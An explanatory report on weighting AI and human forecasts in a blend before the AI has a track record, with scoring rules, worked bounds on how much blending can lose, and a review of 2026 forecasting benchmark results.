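# Blending human and AI forecasts as a hedge before the AI has a track record

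## Track records, scoring, and where AI forecasters stand in 2026

An AI forecaster is a language model, or a system built around one, that gives probabilities for future events. Its users often already have a human forecast of the same event, from a panel or a prediction market, and must decide what to do when the two differ. Suppose a pension fund asks whether a trade agreement will still be in force in ten years. A crowd of human forecasters puts the chance at 80%, and an AI forecaster puts it at 5%. None of this AI's ten-year forecasts has come due, so nobody can check how good it is at them. The fund must choose now whether to go with the crowd, go with the AI or average the two.

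The fund is invented, but AI forecasters do answer questions like this one. In his July 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander described asking a system from the startup FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system searched and reasoned for about five minutes, then answered 7%. That may be an excellent forecast, but nobody can score it until 2040 unless colds halve sooner.

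### Forecasts, scores and the blend

A forecast can be scored only after its question resolves, meaning the outcome is known. A forecaster's track record is its scores on questions it answered before they resolved. This timing matters more for language models than for people, because a model's training data may contain the answer. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests AI forecasting using only questions that had no known answer when forecasters submitted their predictions.

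"The human forecast" usually means a single number that represents a group. It is often the median. If five people say 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 95%, the median is 80%. It can also be a market price. When a contract that pays $1 if the event happens trades at 80 cents, traders are treating the event as roughly 80% likely.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the trade agreement survives, the crowd's 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the AI's 5% scores 0.9025. If it lapses, the crowd scores 0.64 and the AI scores 0.0025. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline for a forecaster with no information.

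The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and again lower is better. If the agreement survives, the crowd scores −ln(0.8) = 0.22 and the AI −ln(0.05) = 3.00. The Brier and log scores differ most on confident misses. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible on a single question, but an infinite log score.

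Averages of such scores can be fragile when there are few questions. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters (people who have repeatedly done well in forecasting tournaments), compares their probabilities on the eve of the election with prices on the prediction market Polymarket across 16 races. The superforecasters averaged 0.086 and the market 0.101, counting Alaska, then still undecided, as a Democratic win. A Republican win there would have moved the averages to 0.108 and 0.130, so one state could shift either average by more than the gap between them. Iowa alone, where the superforecasters gave the winner 52% and the market gave him 43%, accounts for about two fifths of that gap.

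The skill gap, Δ, is the AI's Brier score minus the humans' on the same questions, so it is positive when the AI is worse. The pension fund doesn't know Δ for ten-year questions, but it can see how far apart the AI and human forecasts are, and that distance limits how much averaging them can worsen the Brier score.

A blend is a single forecast that combines the AI's and the humans', by default as a weighted average:

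blend = w × (AI forecast) + (1 − w) × (human forecast)

The AI weight, w, runs from 0 (ignore the AI) to 1 (ignore the humans). At w = 0.2 the fund's blend is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 80% = 65%. At w = 0.5 it is 42.5%. The fund could easily make different investments at those two probabilities, so the choice of w matters, and a track record is the obvious basis for it.

### The record over weeks and months

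AI forecasters now have track records, and they are good on short-term questions. The cleanest comparison with humans comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems ("bots") and pays a panel of professional forecasters ("Pros") to answer some of the same questions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, reports the spring results. The tournament had 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May 2026. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions, and the bots could not see their answers.

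Metaculus then compared the Pros with a team of the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros had not answered. It combined each team's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions. On the head-to-head score, zero means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the Pros did better. The bot team scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37). The bot team for the second quarter of 2025 had scored −20.03 (interval −28.63 to −11.41).

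A newer season has since come in. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put the bot team at −0.26, and gave the whole series:

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

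Most of the change came in one jump. There was no steady improvement over the first four seasons, and the small step from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The last two rows do not prove that the bots and the Pros are equal, since the spring interval is consistent with a bot team almost five points worse than the Pros or one somewhat better. The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the shared spring questions, but the averages were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

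The near-tie with the Pros came from a team of bots, which matters to anyone thinking of using a single AI. The best spring bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while combinations of two to ten bots scored around −2, though Metaculus warns that the differences among small teams are mostly noise. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every individual bot that spring, but by summer only four did. Adding more bots stopped helping quite soon, and the median of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, according to Wilson. The apparent parity therefore applies to combined forecasts from bots that had already performed well, and not to a bot picked at random from the same tournament.

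The other large body of evidence is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its questions are either market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, or dataset questions, made by applying templates to data series (for instance, whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date). When Karger and colleagues first compared superforecasters with language models in 2024, on 200 questions, the superforecasters beat the best model (p < 0.001).

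In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the British startup Cassi, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median, the first non-anonymous entry to do so. The institute tested the hypothesis that each AI was as accurate as the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't demonstrate it, so the "likely" in the title is fair.

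The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the AI systems of 2026 have answered different questions. It therefore compares the two groups by adjusting statistically for question difficulty, and it warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared about a week later and pressed the point hard. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections stand up:

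- The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas in normal practice they discuss and revise. A team would probably have been harder to beat.
- Many "market questions" could as well have been dataset questions. Two of the institute's own examples were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.
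- Some models copy. When ForecastBench showed GPT-4.5 the current market price, the model's forecasts correlated 0.994 with it.

The first objection matters to a client who would otherwise pay for a superforecasting team, but less to someone whose human forecast is the median of an open crowd. Good Judgment also cited the Pros' large winning margins on Metaculus as support, but that argument no longer held when the spring results came out about six weeks later.

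The copying objection is the most serious because it bears on whether an AI adds anything to the human forecast. In August, an independent analyst examined it in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), scoring 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price that each had been shown. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than that price and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is weak for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its rank on the same leaderboard.

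Dominus also looked at the models that ForecastBench itself runs twice, with and without the price in the prompt. On a scale where 50 is what constant answers of 50% would earn and 100 is perfect, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Handing the price back unchanged would have earned 70.93. These were plain models without the search tools and elaborate set-ups of the leading systems, so the result says little about how Cassi's system would do unaided. It does show that a respectable score on market questions can be mostly a human achievement. (The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some of their written reasoning leans on them.)

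The obvious remedy is to ask superforecasters again. The institute promised a new round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Until they do, ForecastBench's comparison of AI with superforecasters relies on forecasts that 39 people made once, on 21 July 2024. For market questions, it relies on the 57 that have since resolved.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time. The Hindustan Times reported that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, working alone in Texas, built the winning system and estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

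The result is impressive, but the test is loose, because the humans who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best available and the questions run for about four months. A forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing startups, made a similar point while the Cup was still running, likening such results to exhibition matches in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus.

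On the evidence so far, the best AI systems of 2026 are close to the best humans on questions that resolve within a few months and have news or data to search. Giving them no weight on such questions would be hard to defend. In February, Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI would pass its Pros only by the middle of 2027, but that projection was for off-the-shelf models with a standard prompt. Specialised systems drew roughly level with the Pros sooner.

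### Where there is no record

None of this answers the pension fund's question, because a track record applies only to the kind of question it was earned on. An AI that is well proven on quarterly car deliveries can still be unproven on whether a treaty will survive.

The clearest gap in the track record is at long horizons. For each dataset question, ForecastBench asks forecasters for eight probabilities, for dates from 7 days to 10 years ahead. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so their three-year forecasts come due in July 2027 and their ten-year forecasts in 2034. By then, few people will still use the AI models those results describe. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April 2026 that the questions scored so far are heavily weighted towards short horizons. For an AI system that first appeared in the spring of 2026, even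 one-year forecasts have yet to come due.

Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting startup Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasts that span years. His view is notable because his employer sells AI forecasts, but it is a hunch, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test it.

A second gap is conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win. Much policy advice takes this form. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten reported, from conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, that the institute had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters, but would not guess whether they were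 better or worse than an average smart person. The company Cassi disagrees. It is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. Its confidence is not a track record, but scores may arrive soon, since the institute expected results from a new benchmark within months.

ForecastBench could in principle have supplied some of the missing evidence, but it has no human scores for questions about pairs of events. These pairs made up half of the original question set for AI systems. For each pair, the forecaster had to give the probability of both events, of one without the other, and so on, and conditional probabilities can be calculated from those answers by division. Karger and colleagues left the pairs out of the human question set because superforecasters' time is expensive.

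Some questions never resolve, such as whether electing one party would cause a recession, because we can observe the economy under only one election result. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. This may yield scores for causal forecasts inside the game, but no one knows how well those scores would hold outside it.

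Human and AI forecasters both have a poor record on progress in AI itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, the top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated how fast AI would advance year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, a forecast the blog counts among the failures. Some experts think these errors were a single correlated miss that need not recur. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical base rates doesn't work in this field. Either way, averaging human and AI forecasts gives little protection when both err in the same direction.

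The fund's human crowd in the opening example has no ten-year record behind its 80% either, unless it has been forecasting since 2016 or earlier. Astral Codex Ten could point to only one study of very long-range forecasts, covering twenty-five years, and the forecasters were human.

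## How much a weighted average can lose when one forecaster is wrong

The pension fund can work out before anything resolves what averaging its two forecasts could cost. The crowd is at 80%, the AI is at 5%, and with an AI weight of 0.2 the blend is 65%. There are only two possible outcomes, so the fund can write down all the Brier scores now:

| Outcome | Humans (80%) | AI (5%) | Blend (65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
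| Agreement survives | 0.04 | 0.9025 | 0.1225 |
| Agreement lapses | 0.64 | 0.0025 | 0.4225 |

If the agreement survives, the AI was badly wrong. The fund's Brier score would be 0.8625 worse than the crowd's if it had followed the AI alone, but only 0.0825 worse with the blend. The AI had a fifth of the weight, yet the blend's increase is less than a tenth of the AI's, because the Brier score squares the error and so penalizes a huge miss far more than a moderate one.

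If the agreement lapses, the AI was right, and hedging leaves the fund with a forecast 0.42 worse than the AI's alone, though still 0.2175 better than the crowd's.

This is a good trade if the agreement's real chance of surviving is below 72.5%, the midpoint between the crowd's 80% and the blend's 65%, because the blend then has the better expected Brier score. The fund can therefore expect to gain from giving the AI some weight if it thinks the crowd is more than 7.5 percentage points too high, even if it also thinks the AI's 5% is far too low.

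The fund can calculate the maximum loss before it sees the AI's forecast. If the AI's weight is w, the blend's Brier score on any single question can exceed the humans' by at most w/(2 − w), which is 0.11 at w = 0.2 and 0.33 at w = 0.5. At w = 0.2, the worst case occurs when the AI is certain of the wrong answer and the humans gave the right one a probability of about 56%.

### The blend identity

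Over many questions, two quantities determine how the blend does compared with the humans. To see why, write h for the human forecast on one question, a for the AI forecast and y for the outcome (1 or 0). The blend p is the human forecast moved a fraction w of the way towards the AI's, so its error is

p − y = (h − y) + w(a − h)

and squaring gives

(p − y)² = (h − y)² + 2w(h − y)(a − h) + w²(a − h)²

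The middle term is awkward, because it depends on whether the AI departs from the humans in the direction of the truth or away from it. But setting w = 1 turns the blend into the AI forecast, so the same expansion gives the AI's own squared error:

(a − y)² = (h − y)² + 2(h − y)(a − h) + (a − h)²

Solving this for 2(h − y)(a − h) and substituting the result into the line for the blend gives

(p − y)² = (h − y)² + w[(a − y)² − (h − y)²] − w(1 − w)(a − h)²

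Now average over all the questions. The square bracket becomes the skill gap, Δ. The average of (a − h)² is the disagreement, D. The result is the blend identity:

**blend's Brier score = humans' Brier score + wΔ − w(1 − w)D**

On the fund's question, if the agreement survives, this comes to 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.8625 − 0.16 × 0.5625 = 0.1225, as in the table.

The identity is exact as long as w is the same on every question, even if both forecasters are poor or their errors are correlated. It is a case of the ambiguity decomposition. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a short proof that, for any number of forecasters and any weights that sum to 1, the squared error of the blend equals the weighted average of the forecasters' squared errors minus the weighted average of their squared distances from the blend.

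The term wΔ is what the fund would lose on average if it followed the AI on a randomly chosen fraction w of questions and the humans on the rest. The term w(1 − w)D is how much averaging the forecasts, instead of picking between them, reduces that loss. This reduction doesn't depend on who turns out to be right, so on the trade agreement it is 0.09 whether the agreement survives or lapses.

The discount is why a mediocre forecaster can be worth including. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) applied the decomposition to teams of language models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Grok 4 was the third most accurate of their five models, but removing it from the best team reduced accuracy more than removing any other model, because its forecasts were the least similar to the others'. They report no confidence intervals, so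 the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

### When the AI adds something, and the best weight

The blend beats the humans when the discount exceeds the AI's weighted extra error, that is, when Δ < (1 − w)D. A positive weight can help only if the AI's extra error is smaller than D, and the limit is higher at lower weights. At w = 0.2, the extra error must be below 0.8D, while in an equal average it must be below 0.5D.

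An AI that copies the human forecast has a D near zero, so blending it in neither helps nor hurts, whatever its score. The ForecastBench models that mostly returned the market price they had been shown have this problem.

But a large D does not by itself make the AI useful in a blend. Suppose the AI's forecasts are just the humans' forecasts with random noise added. The noise raises the AI's average squared error by the average square of the noise, so Δ = D and blending in the AI doesn't help, however large the disagreement. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, state the condition using the average product of the disagreement (a − h) and the human error (h − y). When the product is negative, the AI tends to differ from the humans in the direction that corrects their errors, and giving it some weight helps; when it is positive, the AI tends to make their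 errors worse. In this report's terms the product equals (Δ − D)/2, so their condition is the same as Δ < D.

To find the best weight, treat the right-hand side of the identity as a function of w. Its slope is Δ − D + 2wD, and setting that to zero gives

**w\* = ½(1 − Δ/D)**

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. If D is zero the forecasts are identical and the weight doesn't matter.

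| Skill gap | Best AI weight | Improvement on the humans' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Δ = D (AI much worse) | 0 | none |
| Δ = D/2 | 0.25 | D/16 |
| Δ = 0 (equal skill) | 0.5 | D/4 |
| Δ = −D/2 | 0.75 | 9D/16 |
| Δ = −D (AI much better) | 1 | D |

In the bottom row, the human forecasts add nothing because they are only as informative as the AI's forecasts with noise added. The reverse is true in the top row. Between those rows, even the worse forecaster deserves some weight. Tiwari and colleagues stress this point, and in their data a fitted combination improved on the existing forecasts even though the best language model's Brier score was about 25% worse.

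When Δ is larger than D, the formula gives the AI a negative weight, so the best blend would move away from the AI's forecast. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) appears to report such a case, since blending the market price with the average of four language models made it slightly less accurate even when the models' average got only 20% of the weight. A negative weight might be right for a forecaster with a long and reliably bad record, but zero is a more sensible floor for one with no record.

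A small error in the weight does little harm. When w\* lies between 0 and 1, a blend at any other weight w scores worse than the best blend by D(w − w\*)². Every weight between 0 and twice w\* therefore beats the humans, and larger weights do worse than them. For example, suppose the humans average 0.15, the AI averages 0.19 and D is 0.08. The best weight is then 0.25, and the blend scores 0.145. A weight of 0.15 or 0.35 gives 0.1458. At 0.5 the blend only matches the humans, and at 0.75 it scores 0.165.

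The gain in that example is only 0.005, which is typical of the formula's results when the AI is clearly the weaker forecaster. The chance that the AI is better than anyone knows is a stronger reason to include it in the blend than the small expected improvement.

The formula also shows why using one weight for every question can improve the score less than using a separate weight for each kind. Suppose that half of the fund's questions are quarterly, with a D of 0.04 and a best weight of 0.5, and half are ten-year questions, with a D of 0.12 and a best weight of 0.1. Tiwari and colleagues prove that the best single weight is an average of the separate best weights, with each counted in proportion to its kind's share of the questions times its D. Here that is 0.2, which improves the fund's average score by 0.0032, while the two separate weights would improve it by 0.0056. But the fund would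 get the full 0.0056 only if it knew both best weights. It has to estimate them, and splitting the questions by kind leaves less evidence for each estimate.

That is the main difficulty with the formula in general: it needs Δ, which the fund won't know until questions resolve.

### A ceiling on the log score

Because the log score has no upper limit, one confident miss can swamp years of good forecasts. A weighted average protects against this too, and the proof takes one line. Whatever happens, the blend's probability for it is w times the AI's probability plus (1 − w) times the humans', and the AI's part can't be negative. So the blend always gives the actual outcome at least (1 − w) times the probability that the humans gave it. Taking logarithms:

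**blend's log score ≤ humans' log score + ln(1/(1 − w))**

The extra term is 0.105 at w = 0.1, 0.223 at w = 0.2 and 0.693 at w = 0.5. If the trade agreement survives, the blend at w = 0.2 scores 0.431 against the humans' 0.223, a loss of 0.208. If the AI had said 0% instead of 5%, the loss would have been 0.223, the most any AI forecast could cause at that weight.

This is the simplest case of a standard result about mixtures of forecasters. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) states that a mixture's log loss exceeds any member's by at most the logarithm of 1 over that member's starting weight, and that with suitable updating the same bound applies to the total loss over a sequence of questions.

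The blend's log score also can't be worse than the AI's by more than ln(1/w), where w is the AI's weight. At w = 0.2, that limit is 1.61. This is much looser than the limit relative to the humans, but it is useful when the humans give 0% to something that then happens. If the AI gave that event 5%, the blend at w = 0.2 gave it 1%, for a score of 4.6, which is bad but finite.

### Averaging log-odds has no such ceiling

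The main alternative to a weighted average of probabilities is to average the two forecasters' log-odds, with weights w and 1 − w, and convert the result back into a probability. An event's odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 80%, for example, gives odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39.

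With the humans at 80% and the AI at 5%, it makes little difference which method the fund uses. But the two come apart as the AI grows more confident (all figures at w = 0.2):

| AI forecast | Plain blend | Log-odds blend | Log-odds blend's extra log score over the humans' if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% | 63% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 64% | 55% | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 64% | 43% | 0.62 |
| 0.01% | 64% | 32% | 0.90 |
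| 0.0001% | 64% | 16% | 1.61 |

The plain blend can never fall below 64%, because the humans' share alone contributes that much. Even with only a fifth of the weight on the AI, the log-odds blend can fall arbitrarily close to zero if the AI is confident enough that the event won't happen.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, show by example that no method of learning weights for log-odds blends can be safe against arbitrary forecasts. In their example, one forecaster gives the eventual outcome a tiny probability, the other gives it 50%, and the blend's loss grows without limit as the first forecaster's probability shrinks toward zero. If the second forecaster is perfect from then on, the blend can never catch up with it.

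They nevertheless favour log-odds blending when the forecasters are calibrated, meaning that of the events a forecaster puts at 10%, about 10% happen. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 50%. An equal log-odds blend gives about 3%, and a plain average gives about 25%. If the first forecaster is calibrated, its 0.1% reflects very strong evidence, while the other's 50% reflects none, so 3% looks much more sensible than 25%. They also give an example with three outcomes. One forecaster has almost ruled out the first outcome, another has almost ruled out the second, and each splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two. The log-odds method gives the third outcome about 95%, while a plain average gives it 50%.

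In those examples the plain average is clearly not extreme enough. But the argument for averaging log-odds depends on calibration, which nobody can check in an AI without resolved forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee still holds under a somewhat weaker assumption, that no forecaster understates an outcome's probability by more than a constant factor. An AI that gives 0.01% to things that happen one time in five understates their probability by a factor of 2,000. Until a track record can rule out errors that large, the plain average is the safer choice.

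A more theoretical argument favors log-odds averaging, which seems at first to contradict this. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, showed that each scoring rule has a matching way to blend forecasts. Plain averaging matches the Brier score, and log-odds averaging matches the log score. The matching method gives the largest guaranteed improvement over choosing one forecaster at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. For example, on the trade agreement, the log-odds blend improves on a random choice by 0.31 in log score whether or not the agreement survives. The plain blend improves on it by 0.35 in one case but only 0.25 in the other.

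The apparent contradiction comes from the choice of benchmark. A fund that picks its forecaster at random is already exposed to the AI's largest errors, and doing better than that by a fixed amount helps little when those errors have no limit. A fund that would otherwise ignore the AI wants a guarantee relative to the human forecasters, and only the plain average provides one.

The choice also depends on which differences between probabilities matter. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues for the log score and log-odds blending for predicting extreme weather, and for the Brier score and plain averaging for identifying close political races. For a rare disaster, the difference between 1% and 0.1% can be all that matters, and a plain average with a crowd forecast of 5% will obscure it.

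### Medians, caps and extremizing

Forecasting systems rarely use only a single average. They also take medians, trim outliers, cap extreme forecasts or move the final probability closer to 0 or 1, and each of these steps changes how much the blend can lose.

The median of two numbers is their mean, so a median differs from a simple average only when the AI's forecast is added to the individual human forecasts as one more vote. If five people forecast 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 95%, their median is 80%. Adding an AI at 5% moves the median to 75%, and an AI at 0.01% would move it no further. The shift is small because the middle human forecasts are close together. If the people were at 10%, 10%, 90%, 90% and 90%, the same AI would move the median from 90% to 50%. If the event then happened, the log score would be 0.59 worse than the human median's, whereas averaging all six forecasts, which gives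 the AI a weight of one sixth, can never lose more than 0.18 to the human average. Medians also fail if the AI gets too many votes, since six runs of one model would outvote the five people.

Trimming is a compromise that drops the most extreme forecasts at each end and averages the rest. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, studied it for panels where a limited share of members may report anything, even in collusion. If k members might be corrupt and the loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the best worst-case rule is to drop the k highest and k lowest reports and average the others. Under squared error, which the Brier score uses, a different rule is best. The theorem also assumes that members report only "high" or "low" and are equally well informed when honest, so it doesn't apply directly to a crowd plus an AI.

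Trimming discards the AI's forecast when it is the outlier, which is when it disagrees most with the humans and would be most valuable if right. In ordinary use, the choice between the mean, trimmed mean and median may hardly matter. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) combined ten runs of its own system on ForecastBench questions and reported Brier scores of 0.1140 for the mean, 0.1142 for the trimmed mean and 0.1138 for the median. But ten runs of one system are a poor test of how well each method protects against a single bad forecaster.

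Aitchison and colleagues keep their combined forecast between 5% and 95%, which keeps the log score finite. The same cap on a plain blend at w = 0.2 leaves the 0.223 ceiling on the loss unchanged, because it either raises the probability of what happened, which improves the score, or lowers it to 95%, which worsens the score by at most 0.05. The cap worsens scores on easy questions that everyone gets right and on rare events, where a true chance of 0.1% becomes a forecast of 5%.

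Capping the AI's forecast before blending does almost nothing for a plain average, which already limits how much a wrong AI forecast can worsen the score. A log-odds blend has no such limit without a cap. If the AI's forecast is capped between 5% and 95% and given a weight of 0.2, the log-odds blend's log score can be worse than the humans' by at most 0.2 × ln(20) = 0.60, which is a looser limit than the plain average's.

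Language models' forecasts are often too close to 50%, and averages of forecasts tend to be as well. A common correction, called extremizing, multiplies the log-odds by a factor greater than 1. Alur and colleagues used √3, about 1.73, and the Brier score of their forecasts fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They also point out that extremizing moves a forecast on the wrong side of 50% further in the wrong direction.

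Extremizing after blending breaks the guarantee. At w = 0.5 the fund's blend is 42.5%, and extremizing by a factor of 1.73 lowers it to 37%. If the agreement survives, the blend then scores 0.77 worse than the humans, which exceeds the 0.69 ceiling. The excess loss is larger when forecasts are near 0% or 100%. If the humans and the AI both forecast 1%, the extremized blend is 0.035%, and if the event happens it scores 7.96, compared with 4.61 for the humans. Because the two forecasts agree, the extra loss comes entirely from extremizing.

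If the AI's forecasts are underconfident, one can extremize them before averaging them with the human forecasts. The log-score ceiling still holds, because it applies to any AI forecast, including an extremized one.

### What the guarantee does not cover

These limits apply to scores, but people mostly use forecasts to make decisions. Suppose the fund is considering an investment that gains $30 million if the trade agreement survives and loses $70 million if it lapses. The investment is worth making only if survival is at least 70% likely, so the fund would invest based on the crowd's 80% forecast but not on the blend's 65%. If the agreement then survives, the fund has missed a $30 million gain, the same amount it would have missed by following the AI's 5% forecast alone. Blending reduced the AI's damage to the Brier score by more than nine tenths but did not reduce the gain the fund missed.

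Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that better Brier scores don't establish better decisions. The fund can at least tell in advance when the AI's forecast could change its decision. If the humans forecast 80% and w = 0.2, the blend will be between 64% and 84% whatever the AI forecasts, so the AI could change a decision that has a threshold of 70% but not one that has a threshold of 50%. Where the fund can scale its stake with the probability, a small shift in the blend changes the investment only slightly, and the hedge works more as intended.

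Near a decision threshold, even the choice of blending method can change the decision. Neyman and Roughgarden's 2021 paper opens with a meteorologist who must give the governor of Florida one number for the chance that a hurricane hits Miami, based on three equally trusted models that put it at 10%, 25% and 70%. The plain average is 35%, the log-odds average is 31% and the median is 25%. If a mass evacuation is worthwhile above one in three, the governor would evacuate based on the plain average but not the log-odds average or the median.

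A limit on the average score also doesn't control which question the loss falls on. Average Brier and log scores count every question equally, but the stakes are rarely equal. Suppose engineers put the chance that a dam fails at 10%, an AI puts it at 0.1%, and the operator averages them equally and gets about 5%. Reinforcing the dam makes sense only above 8%, so the operator leaves it alone, and it fails and floods the people downstream. The blend's Brier score on this question is 0.09 worse than the engineers', which would barely change an average over a thousand questions, and its log score is still within the promised limit.

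Finally, a low AI weight keeps the blend close to the human forecast even when the humans are wrong. If the crowd says 99%, the AI says 1% and the event doesn't happen, the blend at w = 0.2 is 79%, with a Brier score of 0.63. That is better than the crowd's 0.98 but far worse than the AI's 0.0001. Treating the human forecast as the safe default makes sense when the humans have a record, but the fund's crowd has no record on ten-year forecasts. The fund can't avoid this risk by choosing a different weight. Moving from w = 0.2 to w = 0.5 would improve its Brier score from 0.42 to 0.18 if the agreement lapses, but worsen it from 0.12 to 0.33 if the agreement survives.

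## Experiments that averaged model forecasts with human crowds and markets

The fund's ten-year questions are a long way from resolving, but researchers have already had language models and human groups forecast the same short-term questions and waited for the outcomes. Some of them then averaged the two forecasts. Their papers usually give the humans' Brier score, the AI's score and the blend's score. They leave out the disagreement D, which is what one needs to judge whether the AI earned its weight. But the blend identity ties these quantities together, and solving it for D gives

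**D = [(1 − w) × humans' score + w × AI's score − blend's score] ÷ [w(1 − w)]**

Every value of D below comes from this kind of arithmetic, not from the papers, and is approximate because published scores are rounded. The square root of D is the typical gap between the two forecasts, so a D of 0.04 means that they typically differ by about 20 percentage points.

### An unproven model that was wrong

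In the summer of 2023 GPT-4 was a few months old and had no forecasting record. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered it in a three-month Metaculus tournament in which 843 people made at least one forecast. They analysed the 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India would land a rover on the moon and whether the United Auto Workers would call a strike. GPT-4 had no web access. It answered each question once, using the background text from Metaculus, which on some questions came with the crowd's median. The human forecast was the crowd's median at the end of the same day, when a typical question had 37 forecasters.

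The crowd's Brier score was 0.07 and GPT-4's was 0.20. With so few questions, GPT-4's score was not statistically distinguishable from 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. The crowd was on the right side of 50% on 22 questions and GPT-4 on 16.

The skill gap Δ was therefore 0.13, and switching from the crowd to GPT-4 would have nearly tripled the Brier score. Giving GPT-4 a fifth of the weight would have produced a score of at most 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.096. The true maximum is slightly lower because two forecasters with such different scores can't have given the same forecasts, so D can't be zero. The smallest D that fits these scores is about 0.033, which lowers the maximum to 0.091. The hedge would therefore have raised the Brier score by at most 0.021, about a sixth of the increase from switching.

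At w = 0.2, GPT-4 would have improved the crowd's forecasts only if D was above 0.16, which means a typical gap of 40 points between their forecasts. This is unlikely, because both were on the right side of 50% on at least 15 of the 23 questions.

Schoenegger and Park published a combined score of 0.13, which makes blending look worse than it was. They averaged the two Brier scores, with a weight of 0.467 on GPT-4, instead of averaging the forecasts and scoring the result, which would have given 0.122 or lower. The weight was also a poor choice. They converted the two forecasters' accuracy into likelihoods of 0.82 and 0.93 and rescaled these to sum to 1, which gave nearly equal weights to forecasters whose Brier scores differed almost threefold.

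The researchers concluded that models like GPT-4 were unlikely to be worth adding to a human aggregate. This seems right for GPT-4 on the questions they tested. The best weight for its forecasts was probably zero, and someone who didn't know this and included them as a hedge would have lost a little accuracy.

### Two blends that beat the humans

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system around GPT-4 that searched for news articles, summarised them and combined six forecasts into one. They tested it on 914 yes-or-no questions from five platforms. About two thirds of the questions came from Polymarket and Manifold, where people trade on outcomes, and most of the rest came from Metaculus. They compared the system's forecast with the platform's running aggregate of human forecasts on up to five dates while each question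 was open, then averaged the results.

The crowd scored 0.149 and the system 0.179. A blend that gave the crowd four times the system's weight (w = 0.2) scored 0.146. Halawi and colleagues chose that weight using 840 earlier questions, separate from the ones scored here.

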